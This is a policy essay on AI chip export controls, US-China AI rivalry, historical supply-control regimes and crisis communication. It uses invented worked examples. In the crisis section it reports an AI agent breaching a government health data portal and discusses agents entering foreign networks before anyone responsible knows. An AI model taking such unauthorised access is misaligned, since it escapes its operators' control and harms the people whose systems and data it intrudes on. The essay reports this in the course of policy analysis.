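Suppose that a state has 100 units of compute. Each year it retires 20 units of worn-out or obsolete chips, makes 20 and imports 100. After a year of normal trade it has

100 − 20 + 20 + 100 = 200

If other states stop all its imports, it has

100 − 20 + 20 = 100

The target of the cut-off has half the computing power it would otherwise have had, but no less than it started with. The denial has stopped its growth without interrupting work already under way, so a model it was training on the day of the cut-off would finish on time.

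The next table continues the example for three years under different assumptions. All the figures are invented, and retirements stay at 20 a year throughout.

| Situation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade continues | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Complete cut-off | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cut-off, but smugglers bring in 25 units a year | 125 | 150 | 175 |
| Cut-off, but domestic output doubles each year (20, 40, 80) | 100 | 120 | 180 |
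| Cut-off, and the state also loses 20 units that it rented abroad | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The state loses something it already had only in the last row. The November rule therefore gives the United States a faster form of pressure than it had before, because the owner of rented chips can end the rental, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre. Access to models can be cut off even faster, as the Anthropic case showed. Pressure through lithography is the slowest. A foundry that cannot buy new machines can use its old ones for years, unless it also loses the engineers and spare parts that keep them running. This makes the servicing clause in the MATCH Act more drastic than a ban on sales.

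A chip cut-off would take a year or more to do much damage, even if it started as soon as others discovered a breach of the compact. That is too slow to deter a government that has the chips it needs and expects a decisive lead within months.

### Who could press the United States

States in the supply chain have very unequal protection. A state that makes nothing essential, such as Brazil or Indonesia, can lose its supply and has nothing to withhold in return. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he does this, such states will depend even more on machines in the United States. Friendly governments can suffer too. Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the exemptions in the November rule, and face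 immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

China is in an intermediate position. It cannot replace the best chips soon, but it has a large stock of chips, a domestic chip industry and ways to retaliate.

The United States has the most compute but depends on other countries for much of the hardware. It has no equivalent of ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV lithography machines. Most of its AI chips are made in Taiwan, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. Any of these three suppliers could in principle halt the growth of American AI, but each would have strong reasons not to. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts American troops. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in California, so the United States could interrupt ASML's production in return. The firms would also lose their best customers.

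The three governments would have a better chance if they acted together, because the United States could not easily replace or punish all of them at once. But even a perfect cut-off that applied to everyone would freeze the ranking, which would benefit the leader. As in the example, a leader with 1,000 units of compute would keep them and still have ten times as much as a state with 100.

China has the most plausible means of pressure. It has already used rare earths successfully against the United States, though in a trade dispute. After a series of escalating restrictions in 2025, the two governments agreed a truce that October, and China suspended some of its controls. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that the suspension for rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, and a separate one for gallium, germanium and antimony in November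 2027. The day after the November rule, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

A shortage of magnets would hurt American car makers and arms manufacturers well before it affected an AI laboratory. It would therefore be a clumsy way to punish a forbidden training run, though possibly an effective one, since those industries have influence in Washington. It would also give other countries a reason to open mines and refineries. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Trump was already promoting deals with allies to reduce their dependence on any one foreign supplier of critical minerals.

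If the United States broke an AI compact, the suppliers best placed to act would be the ones that most need American protection. The other members could instead hope that American voters, courts and Congress would restrain the government, or that China would risk a trade war over the breach.

### Smuggling, substitutes and efficiency

The controls on China do not fully block access to advanced chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs that Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These chips are newer than the H200, and Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle them. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, over suspicions that some of them went to China. A ban on rentals will probably make smuggling more profitable.

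ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. In April 2026 it had put the first figure at more than a third, so these estimates are shaky. According to its model, each additional 10 per cent of the rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop well over half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. It might not stop that much, partly because it exempts computers that only recommend products or content to users. A company "with a leading short-form video platform", probably TikTok's owner ByteDance, provides 69 per cent of the revenue of the operator of Malaysia's two largest rental sites. ByteDance could plausibly say that many of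 its chips are used to recommend videos, which would be difficult to check.

There are some early signs of an effect. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed models for lack of chips, and data centres in the region have spare capacity. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that the Chinese lag, previously three to six months, could grow to nine. But American companies have also made it harder for others to copy their models' abilities through distillation, which means training on the models' outputs, so chips would explain only part of any increase.

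Efficiency also weakens the controls. The United States may have 16 times China's compute, yet its best models are only about six months ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories learn from American models and methods, and so avoid much of the experimentation needed to find what works. It estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If that is right, cutting off chips does not remove one of China's main sources of progress, although a company still needs chips to run a copied model for many users.

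Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry is harder to judge. Trump has argued that if the United States does not sell chips, the Chinese will "make them themselves", and DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips is some evidence for this. But China was trying to build an independent chip industry long before the controls, and selling it more chips would also help its AI companies immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. On present evidence, denying China chips works for at least several years, and it delays Chinese models by months rather than years.

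### Safety or containment

China objects that Americans who talk about AI safety want to hold China back. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown of AI development and continued restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports a broader complaint from the foreign ministry, which accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and called the November rule economic coercion.

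China has an obvious interest in saying this, and the objection fits some measures better than others. The declared purpose of the November rule is to protect American national security and foreign policy, not to make AI safer for everyone. The objection is stronger against proposals that combine a shared slowdown with restrictions on one side's chips. A reasonable test is whether the supplier accepts a similar limit at home, and American export controls do not cap how much compute an American company may use. The conditions on the H200 also make it harder to present the controls as purely a matter of security, because a 25 per cent tariff does not reduce any danger the chip poses.

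A sincere American government would still have trouble convincing China, because the restrictions are already in force. A threat to cut off chips can deter a breach only if the other side can keep its supply by complying. China would lose access to the best chips even if it kept all its promises about AI, so the United States has less to threaten it with. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for compliance, but the 600,000 chips held up in Hong Kong suggest that China may no longer value that offer much.

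## How earlier attempts to control supply compare with AI chips

American control over AI chips looks strong now, but so did American and British control over uranium in 1945. Four earlier efforts to control supply give some idea of how long such positions last. Two covered nuclear materials and equipment, one covered Western technology that the Soviet bloc wanted, and one covered chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In each case it mattered how many suppliers there were, how easily buyers could find a substitute, and whether the suppliers accepted limits on themselves. The last factor is relevant to a compact on frontier AI because it would have to restrain the states that control the chips as well as those that buy them.

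### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that can also yield material for bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bomb, chaired the Trust. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for signs of ore in more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, the richest then known. By 1947 Groves had put $37.5 million into the Trust's account (Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*), a small sum compared with the roughly $2 billion the bomb had cost.

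In December 1945, Groves, the chairman of the Combined Development Trust, gave the US Secretary of War a secret estimate of how much of the supply the Trust's countries controlled (*The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945).

| Uranium | Trust's countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of producing countries | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be commercial | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
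| Large, low-grade deposits for use in ten years or more, whatever the cost | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |

Groves told the secretary that complete control was impossible, but expected Soviet ore to stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The Soviet government disregarded them and took ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It also sent geologists across its territory, and they found promising deposits in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan. By 1948 it was mining enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment, and in August 1949 it tested a bomb.

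The Trust probably delayed the Soviet programme, since getting ore was one of the programme's early difficulties, but nobody can say by how much. The Trust wrongly treated current output as a guide to how much uranium existed. Few people had looked for uranium before the war because it had few uses, and once governments wanted it badly, they found it in many places.

The United States meanwhile proposed to give up national control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the State Department in early 1946, argued that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because the same plants could serve reactors or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Any national uranium mine would then be a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended.

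Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. The Baruch Plan added penalties for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

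While the United States was offering to share the world's uranium, it was secretly trying to corner the supply through the Trust. This cannot have helped its offer, because Stalin knew something of the Trust's work through Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who was a Soviet spy. An American offer to put AI chips under international control would face a similar problem, since China would have to accept inspection while the United States still had most of the chips.

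### A committee with no treaty

From 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes it as an informal body that probably never had a written founding agreement. Members agreed on lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and each government then applied the lists through its own law. A company that wanted to sell a forbidden item needed an exception, which every member had to approve. CoCom could not punish a government that ignored it.

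At first the United States could also use aid to put pressure on Western Europe. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under a 1951 law, the United States could end aid to countries that sold forbidden goods, but it never did. The embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 118 in July 1958, partly because the Korean War had ended and partly because Europeans wanted to trade.

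CoCom's members argued constantly about goods with both civilian and military uses. American companies thought that France, Japan and West Germany let their exporters evade the rules. Europeans suspected the United States of delaying decisions on their requests in order to help its own companies. Of 1,087 requests for exceptions that CoCom considered in 1977, members rejected only 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet the United States also made about half of all requests in the 1970s, largely because it led the world in computers. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) gives an example of the resulting resentment. An American firm applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and Washington agreed because France was already selling similar ones. But France had never asked CoCom for permission and would not admit to the sales, so CoCom turned the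 American firm down.

CoCom survived these quarrels for 44 years. Officials in West Germany and France told the Office of Technology Assessment that nobody questioned the need to keep weapons from the Soviet bloc, so for weapons the arrangement was close to self-enforcing. German officials thought a formal treaty would destroy CoCom, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo in public. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside and could supply some listed goods, though they usually avoided sales that would provoke a serious confrontation.

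The most notorious breach began after an American spy ring told the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. Wrubel recounts that in 1981 Soviet buyers ordered four milling machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan and the computers to guide them from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. The machines could move along nine axes, which suited them to making quieter propellers. The companies obtained export licences by declaring that the machines had only two axes and were for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Japanese licensing officials did not question this, and Western intelligence agencies apparently noticed nothing until 1985.

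Accounts of how the sale was discovered conflict. In one, reported in King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, an employee of the trading firm that arranged the sale tried to blackmail the people involved and then wrote to CoCom. In the other, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. A machine of this type cost $4 million to $5 million, but one Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for the sale. Japan disputed the American view of the damage, and some of the improvement in Soviet submarines came from Soviet engineers' own work.

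CoCom itself could do nothing to Japan or Norway, but both governments acted under strong American pressure. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year and raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and prosecuted its manager. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from the two offending companies for three years. The members did the enforcing, and it had some force because Toshiba Machine's parent company made about a tenth of its sales in the United States.

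CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, and its members cannot veto each other's sales. Without a common enemy, they had little reason to keep CoCom's veto.

### Rules for selling nuclear equipment

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The next year seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines set out what members should check before they sell nuclear equipment or other goods that could help make a bomb. The guidelines are voluntary, each government applies them through its own licensing system, and the group decides everything by consensus.

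Since 1992 the main rule has been that a customer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India did not meet this condition because it had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military plants closed to inspectors. But the United States wanted India as a partner and a customer, and in September 2008 it asked the group for an exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, but they gave way after several days of American pressure and an Indian statement reaffirming its moratorium on nuclear tests.

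The group, formed in response to India's test, had thus exempted India from its most important rule. No member had broken a promise, so there was nothing to censure. China later sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that the sale was covered by an agreement made before China joined the group in 2004. Several members disagreed but could not stop the sale.

Buyers also became suppliers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and had some parts for Libya made in Malaysia. Even so, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons since 1975, and South Africa later dismantled its own. The group deserves some of the credit, but so do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors and the American promises of protection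 that made a bomb less attractive to countries such as Japan and South Korea.

The guidelines limit what members sell but not their own nuclear weapons. Many countries resent this division, and an AI regime in which a few suppliers decided who could have chips would invite the same complaint.

### How most of the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, but they destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs, and they later agreed to end both. Rich countries did so by the mid-1990s and the rest by 2010. Every UN member has joined the protocol.

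DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) explains why the company came to support limits. CFCs had become cheap and not very profitable, especially after the United States banned them in most aerosols. DuPont had identified possible substitutes but stopped developing them in the early 1980s, because they would cost five to ten times as much and nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. An international limit would create a market for substitutes, in which DuPont expected to have an advantage. Refrigerator manufacturers could accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of their costs.

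Substitutes for CFCs were less available in 1987 than people sometimes suppose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, companies still thought alternatives for refrigeration were at least five years away. The Montreal Protocol gave them a commercial reason to finish developing them.

The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Its original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these bans by obeying the limits and reporting its data. In 1990 rich members agreed to pay poorer members' extra costs of giving up the chemicals, and by July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion.

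A simple example shows how trade limits and payments can make joining self-enforcing. The numbers are invented. Suppose that staying out saves a country 4, because it avoids the cost of replacing CFCs, but loses it 10 × s in trade, where s is the share of the world market that belongs to members. It should join if

10 × s > 4

which means once members make up more than 40 per cent of the market. If members also pay half of its replacement costs, staying out saves only 2, and it should join once they make up more than 20 per cent. As in the stag hunt, a country will want to join if it expects most others to. The treaty dealt with the problem of starting by taking effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

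The threat of a trade ban works only if members would carry it out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat was credible because a ban would have benefited the countries imposing it. Without a ban, production could have moved to non-members, undercutting the members' companies and undoing some of the environmental gain. Members never had to impose the restrictions. Barrett contrasts the bans with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which let members suspend a violator from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would have made permits more expensive for the other members, giving them a reason not to act.

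The payments also made the threat of trade bans more legitimate. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) points out that the payments kept poorer countries from being worse off if they joined, and that the trade bans would hurt any country that stayed out.

Members never used the bans, so their effect is hard to separate from that of DuPont's support or the fear of skin cancer. Conditions were also unusually favourable. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that for most countries the estimated benefits of acting outweighed the costs, and that some influential states had reason to act even alone. Violations were also easier to detect than a forbidden training run would be, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC. Others traced the rise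 largely to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### Are chips easier to control than uranium?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the AI supply chain depends on fewer manufacturers than the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each of those sensitive goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Belfield proposes using this concentration to support a compact, by selling advanced chips only to countries whose supervision of AI developers meets an agreed standard. A register of chip owners could start with reports from six companies.

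Having few suppliers does not guarantee control of supply, since the Trust had 97 per cent of uranium output and still failed. It matters more whether a determined buyer could produce its own supply, whatever the cost, and chips seem easier to control on that measure. The Soviet Union needed about three years after the war to find and mine enough ore. A country without advanced lithography machines has to learn to make some of the most complicated equipment in the world, and China is still far behind after years of heavy spending.

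Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile, because a developer that cannot buy new ones soon falls behind. Uranium does not become obsolete, so a country that already has enough for a few bombs can still make them after its supply is cut off. This advantage of controlling chips helps to keep a rival from catching up, but it helps much less to keep a particular ability out of a rival's hands, since that ability requires fewer chips every year.

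Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train in a reasonable time today, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 |
| 2 | 11,111 |
| 3 | 3,704 |

A rival that bought no new chips would still soon have enough old ones, and after three years it could hide them fairly easily. By contrast, the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed. Belfield accepts that large advances in algorithms, or in training across several sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips.

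Civilian demand also makes AI chips harder to control. In 1944 almost nobody outside the bomb project needed much uranium, so the Trust deprived few customers. CFCs had many users, but the whole market was worth $2.7 billion a year in the late 1980s. Nvidia recently earned almost as much in one quarter from selling one older type of chip and related products to China. Belfield argues that controls can leave most of the chip industry alone because the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. That is true, but those are the chips the world's richest companies most want to buy and sell.

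The table compares the earlier controls with those on chips, which the United States has greatly expanded since October 2022.

| Control | Suppliers | Substitutes | How long it lasted | Limits on the suppliers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium trust | Very few in 1945, many later | Ore from newly opened mines | About five years before a Soviet bomb | None; the Baruch Plan would have imposed them later |
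| CoCom | Its members and a few neutral states | Goods from neutral states, espionage, Soviet copies | 1950 to 1994, with many leaks | On sales, not on their own weapons |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 6 to 59 makers of each sensitive good | Black market, home production | Since 1975, with exceptions | On sales, not on their own weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | Few large producers | Safer chemicals at a higher price | Since 1989, almost universal | Yes, the same final phase-out for all |
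| AI chips | One to three at many stages | Weaker Chinese chips, smuggling, rental, better algorithms | Four years so far | On sales, not on their own use |

AI chips have fewer suppliers than most of the goods controlled earlier, but in other ways the controls on them look most like CoCom's. They depend on American pressure and on national laws, they cover goods with large civilian markets, and the strictest government also licenses some of the most valuable sales. CoCom's record suggests that such controls can last for decades if the suppliers fear the same rival, and that they slow that rival without stopping it. On that evidence, chips are a better basis than uranium for delaying a competitor by several years, though probably not for permanently denying it any given ability.

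The success of the Montreal Protocol would be harder to repeat with AI chips. Chip companies have no safer substitute to sell at a higher price to customers who give up AI chips. The trade penalty also works differently, because refusing to import CFCs protected members' own producers from competition, while refusing to export chips takes customers away from them. A government might still refuse to export chips to stop an outsider from overtaking the members, since being overtaken is Finke's main example of a reason to leave an agreement limiting AI. Members would also find it hard to extend a ban to what the chips produce. The protocol's drafters considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and experts found this impractical. Software written by a forbidden model would be at least as hard to recognise.

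The most important difference is that the countries that made CFCs also gave them up. A chip agreement could copy this if the United States and its allies capped their own use of chips and sold to any country that accepted the same cap. Outsiders would then gain something by joining, as they did with the ozone treaty. But the other suppliers would have to be willing to cut off the United States if it exceeded the cap. The United States was a leading member of all four earlier efforts, and none of those efforts ever cut off supplies to it.

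## Preventing crises and conflict between AI powers

Controls on chips can slow a rival's AI development, but they do not stop AI powers from fighting and may give them another reason to fight. A conflict could start if a government mistook an accident for an attack, retaliated for a cyberattack that an AI system carried out, or struck a rival that seemed close to a decisive lead. A dispute over chips or Taiwan could also escalate. A body that can only host talks, share facts and censure members would help more in some of these cases than in others.

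### Why states fight when both would lose

War damages both sides, so two governments that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes fail to agree. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

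One obstacle to a peaceful settlement is private information. If one state puts its chance of winning a war at 75 per cent and the other puts its own at 50 per cent, and each would accept 10 points less to avoid fighting, they will demand at least 65 and 40 per cent of what is in dispute. Those demands add up to 105 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. Better information could bring their estimates closer together, but states have reasons to exaggerate their strength and hide their weaknesses, so a rival may not believe what they say.

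The other main obstacle is commitment. Suppose the disputed thing yields 10 a year, which is worth 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. State A has an even chance of winning today, so war is worth 40 to it. Next year, state B's new AI system will permanently cut A's chance to 20 per cent. A war will then be worth only 10 to A, and B will have no reason to offer it more than that. The most A can get by waiting is all of this year's 10 plus next year's reduced settlement:

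10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

A therefore attacks now, although both would be better off if B kept sharing equally. B can promise to do so, but A has no reason to believe B will keep the promise once B is stronger. More information would not help, because A already fully understands the situation. It might even do harm, since A would not have attacked if it had never heard of B's new system.

A slower shift is less dangerous. If B's system cut A's chance only to 45 per cent, waiting would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 35 = 41.5 and A would keep the peace. A compact that actually slowed the race could therefore prevent a war that a compact for exchanging information could not. War is also less tempting when it would be very destructive. In the original example, A would not attack if its losses from war exceeded 40, and a war between nuclear powers would cause far greater losses.

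### An accident that looks like an attack

Australia said in 2026 that an AI agent from OpenAI had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, since the two countries are allies. A similar breach of sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure would be more dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche observes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

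After an intrusion, a government's denial that it was an attack is weak evidence, because an attacker would deny it too. A warning sent before the victim notices anything is more convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Governments give early warning of 60 per cent of accidents, and attackers send a false warning in 5 per cent of attacks. After a warning, the chance that the intrusion is an attack falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. Without a warning, it rises to about 70 per cent. A notification channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, which is a problem when a government cannot warn of an accident because the company responsible has hidden it or has not noticed it.

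A body that only hosts talks could do a lot to prevent crises. It could get members to agree in advance on what to report, keep technical staff on call and rehearse with them. Censure would help little and might do harm, since a government that expected to be condemned for its accidents would report fewer of them.

Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel that carries only technical information and stays in regular use between emergencies. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state groups, and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. That division is a sensible way to keep the channel out of political quarrels, but a government often cannot tell at first which kind of incident it faces.

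### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

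After Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, both governments published nearly identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither text defined an incident. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. It also records that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

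Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. That account does not mention joint guardrails or military AI, both of which came up the next day in Washington. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but, as KJZZ notes, nobody explained what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

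| Step | What governments published | What officials only described | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both announced it | Bessent expected exchanges on testing models before release | What it will produce |
| AI incident channel (September) | Both announced it | Bessent described it as a direct line for serious incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers |
| Military crisis memorandum (September) | China announced the plan | – | The text |
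| Joint guardrails (November) | Absent from China's account | Trump announced them | Almost everything |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | No written statement | Bessent described it | Which decisions count as major |

Bessent did not present any of this as an end to the race. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying in a speech on 10 November that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. According to the newspaper, he told CNBC ten days later that competition would not affect the military understanding. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

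The guardrails were a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If so, the talks may become harder as that lead shrinks and the risk of a clash grows.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

The incident channel has two Cold War precedents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The next year, the two governments installed a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers launched aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow what the aircraft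 were doing, before Soviet commanders could draw their own conclusions.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further because it also regulated conduct. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement barred simulated attacks on the other side's ships, prescribed signals for ships manoeuvring close together, and required warnings of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. The agreement had no penalties and did not limit either fleet, yet in 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. It was less effective against deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships in the Black Sea bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage the Soviet Union disputed.

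The planned AI channel is closer to the hotline, since it would carry messages but has no published rules of conduct. Such rules would be harder to write for AI than for ships. A captain can see another ship and knows who commands it, and both navies answer to their governments. But private companies run most AI agents, and an agent may enter a foreign network before anyone responsible for it knows. The annual review would be easier to copy. The dialogue could examine incidents already public, such as the Australian breach, without asking either government to reveal secrets.

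The United States and China already have a maritime arrangement of this kind, with rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their officers met under it in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, although Washington had tightened its chip rules two days before the meeting began. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November but announced no specific agreements.

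Other contacts have been more fragile. China suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Because China is willing to close a channel in protest, the channel is less likely to be open in a crisis. A multilateral body could help by keeping technical contacts in both countries whom its secretariat could reach if the channel were closed.

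### Cyberattacks with an uncertain author

A country hit by a cyberattack by an AI system may not know whether criminals, another government or a malfunction was behind it. If criminals were responsible, both the victim's government and the government it suspects would usually want the facts known. A shared technical account could stop the victim from blaming the wrong country, and censure might pressure a government that sheltered the attackers.

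A government that ordered an attack already knows who was responsible and benefits from others' uncertainty. A fact-finding body could inform third countries, but the victim's own intelligence services may also have identified the attacker before the body met. Censure would matter only if other governments were prepared to act on it.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two countries could also agree to keep AI agents away from these systems. This rule would be close to self-enforcing, since even a government willing to steal a rival's secrets would not want that rival to think a nuclear attack had begun.

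### Keeping humans in military decisions

The understanding that Bessent described is also meant to prevent machines from starting or escalating a war by mistake. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Each side can decide which operations count as "major", and an officer who approved a machine's recommendation in a few seconds would arguably satisfy the rule. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule would work.

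Outsiders could rarely check compliance either, since they can see a missile launch but not who approved it. The rule has some chance of holding without verification, because most commanders want to keep control of their own weapons. The temptation to break it would be greatest in a fast-moving war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Liao warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

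In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. This understanding covers far fewer decisions, but there is less doubt about what the two leaders agreed to.

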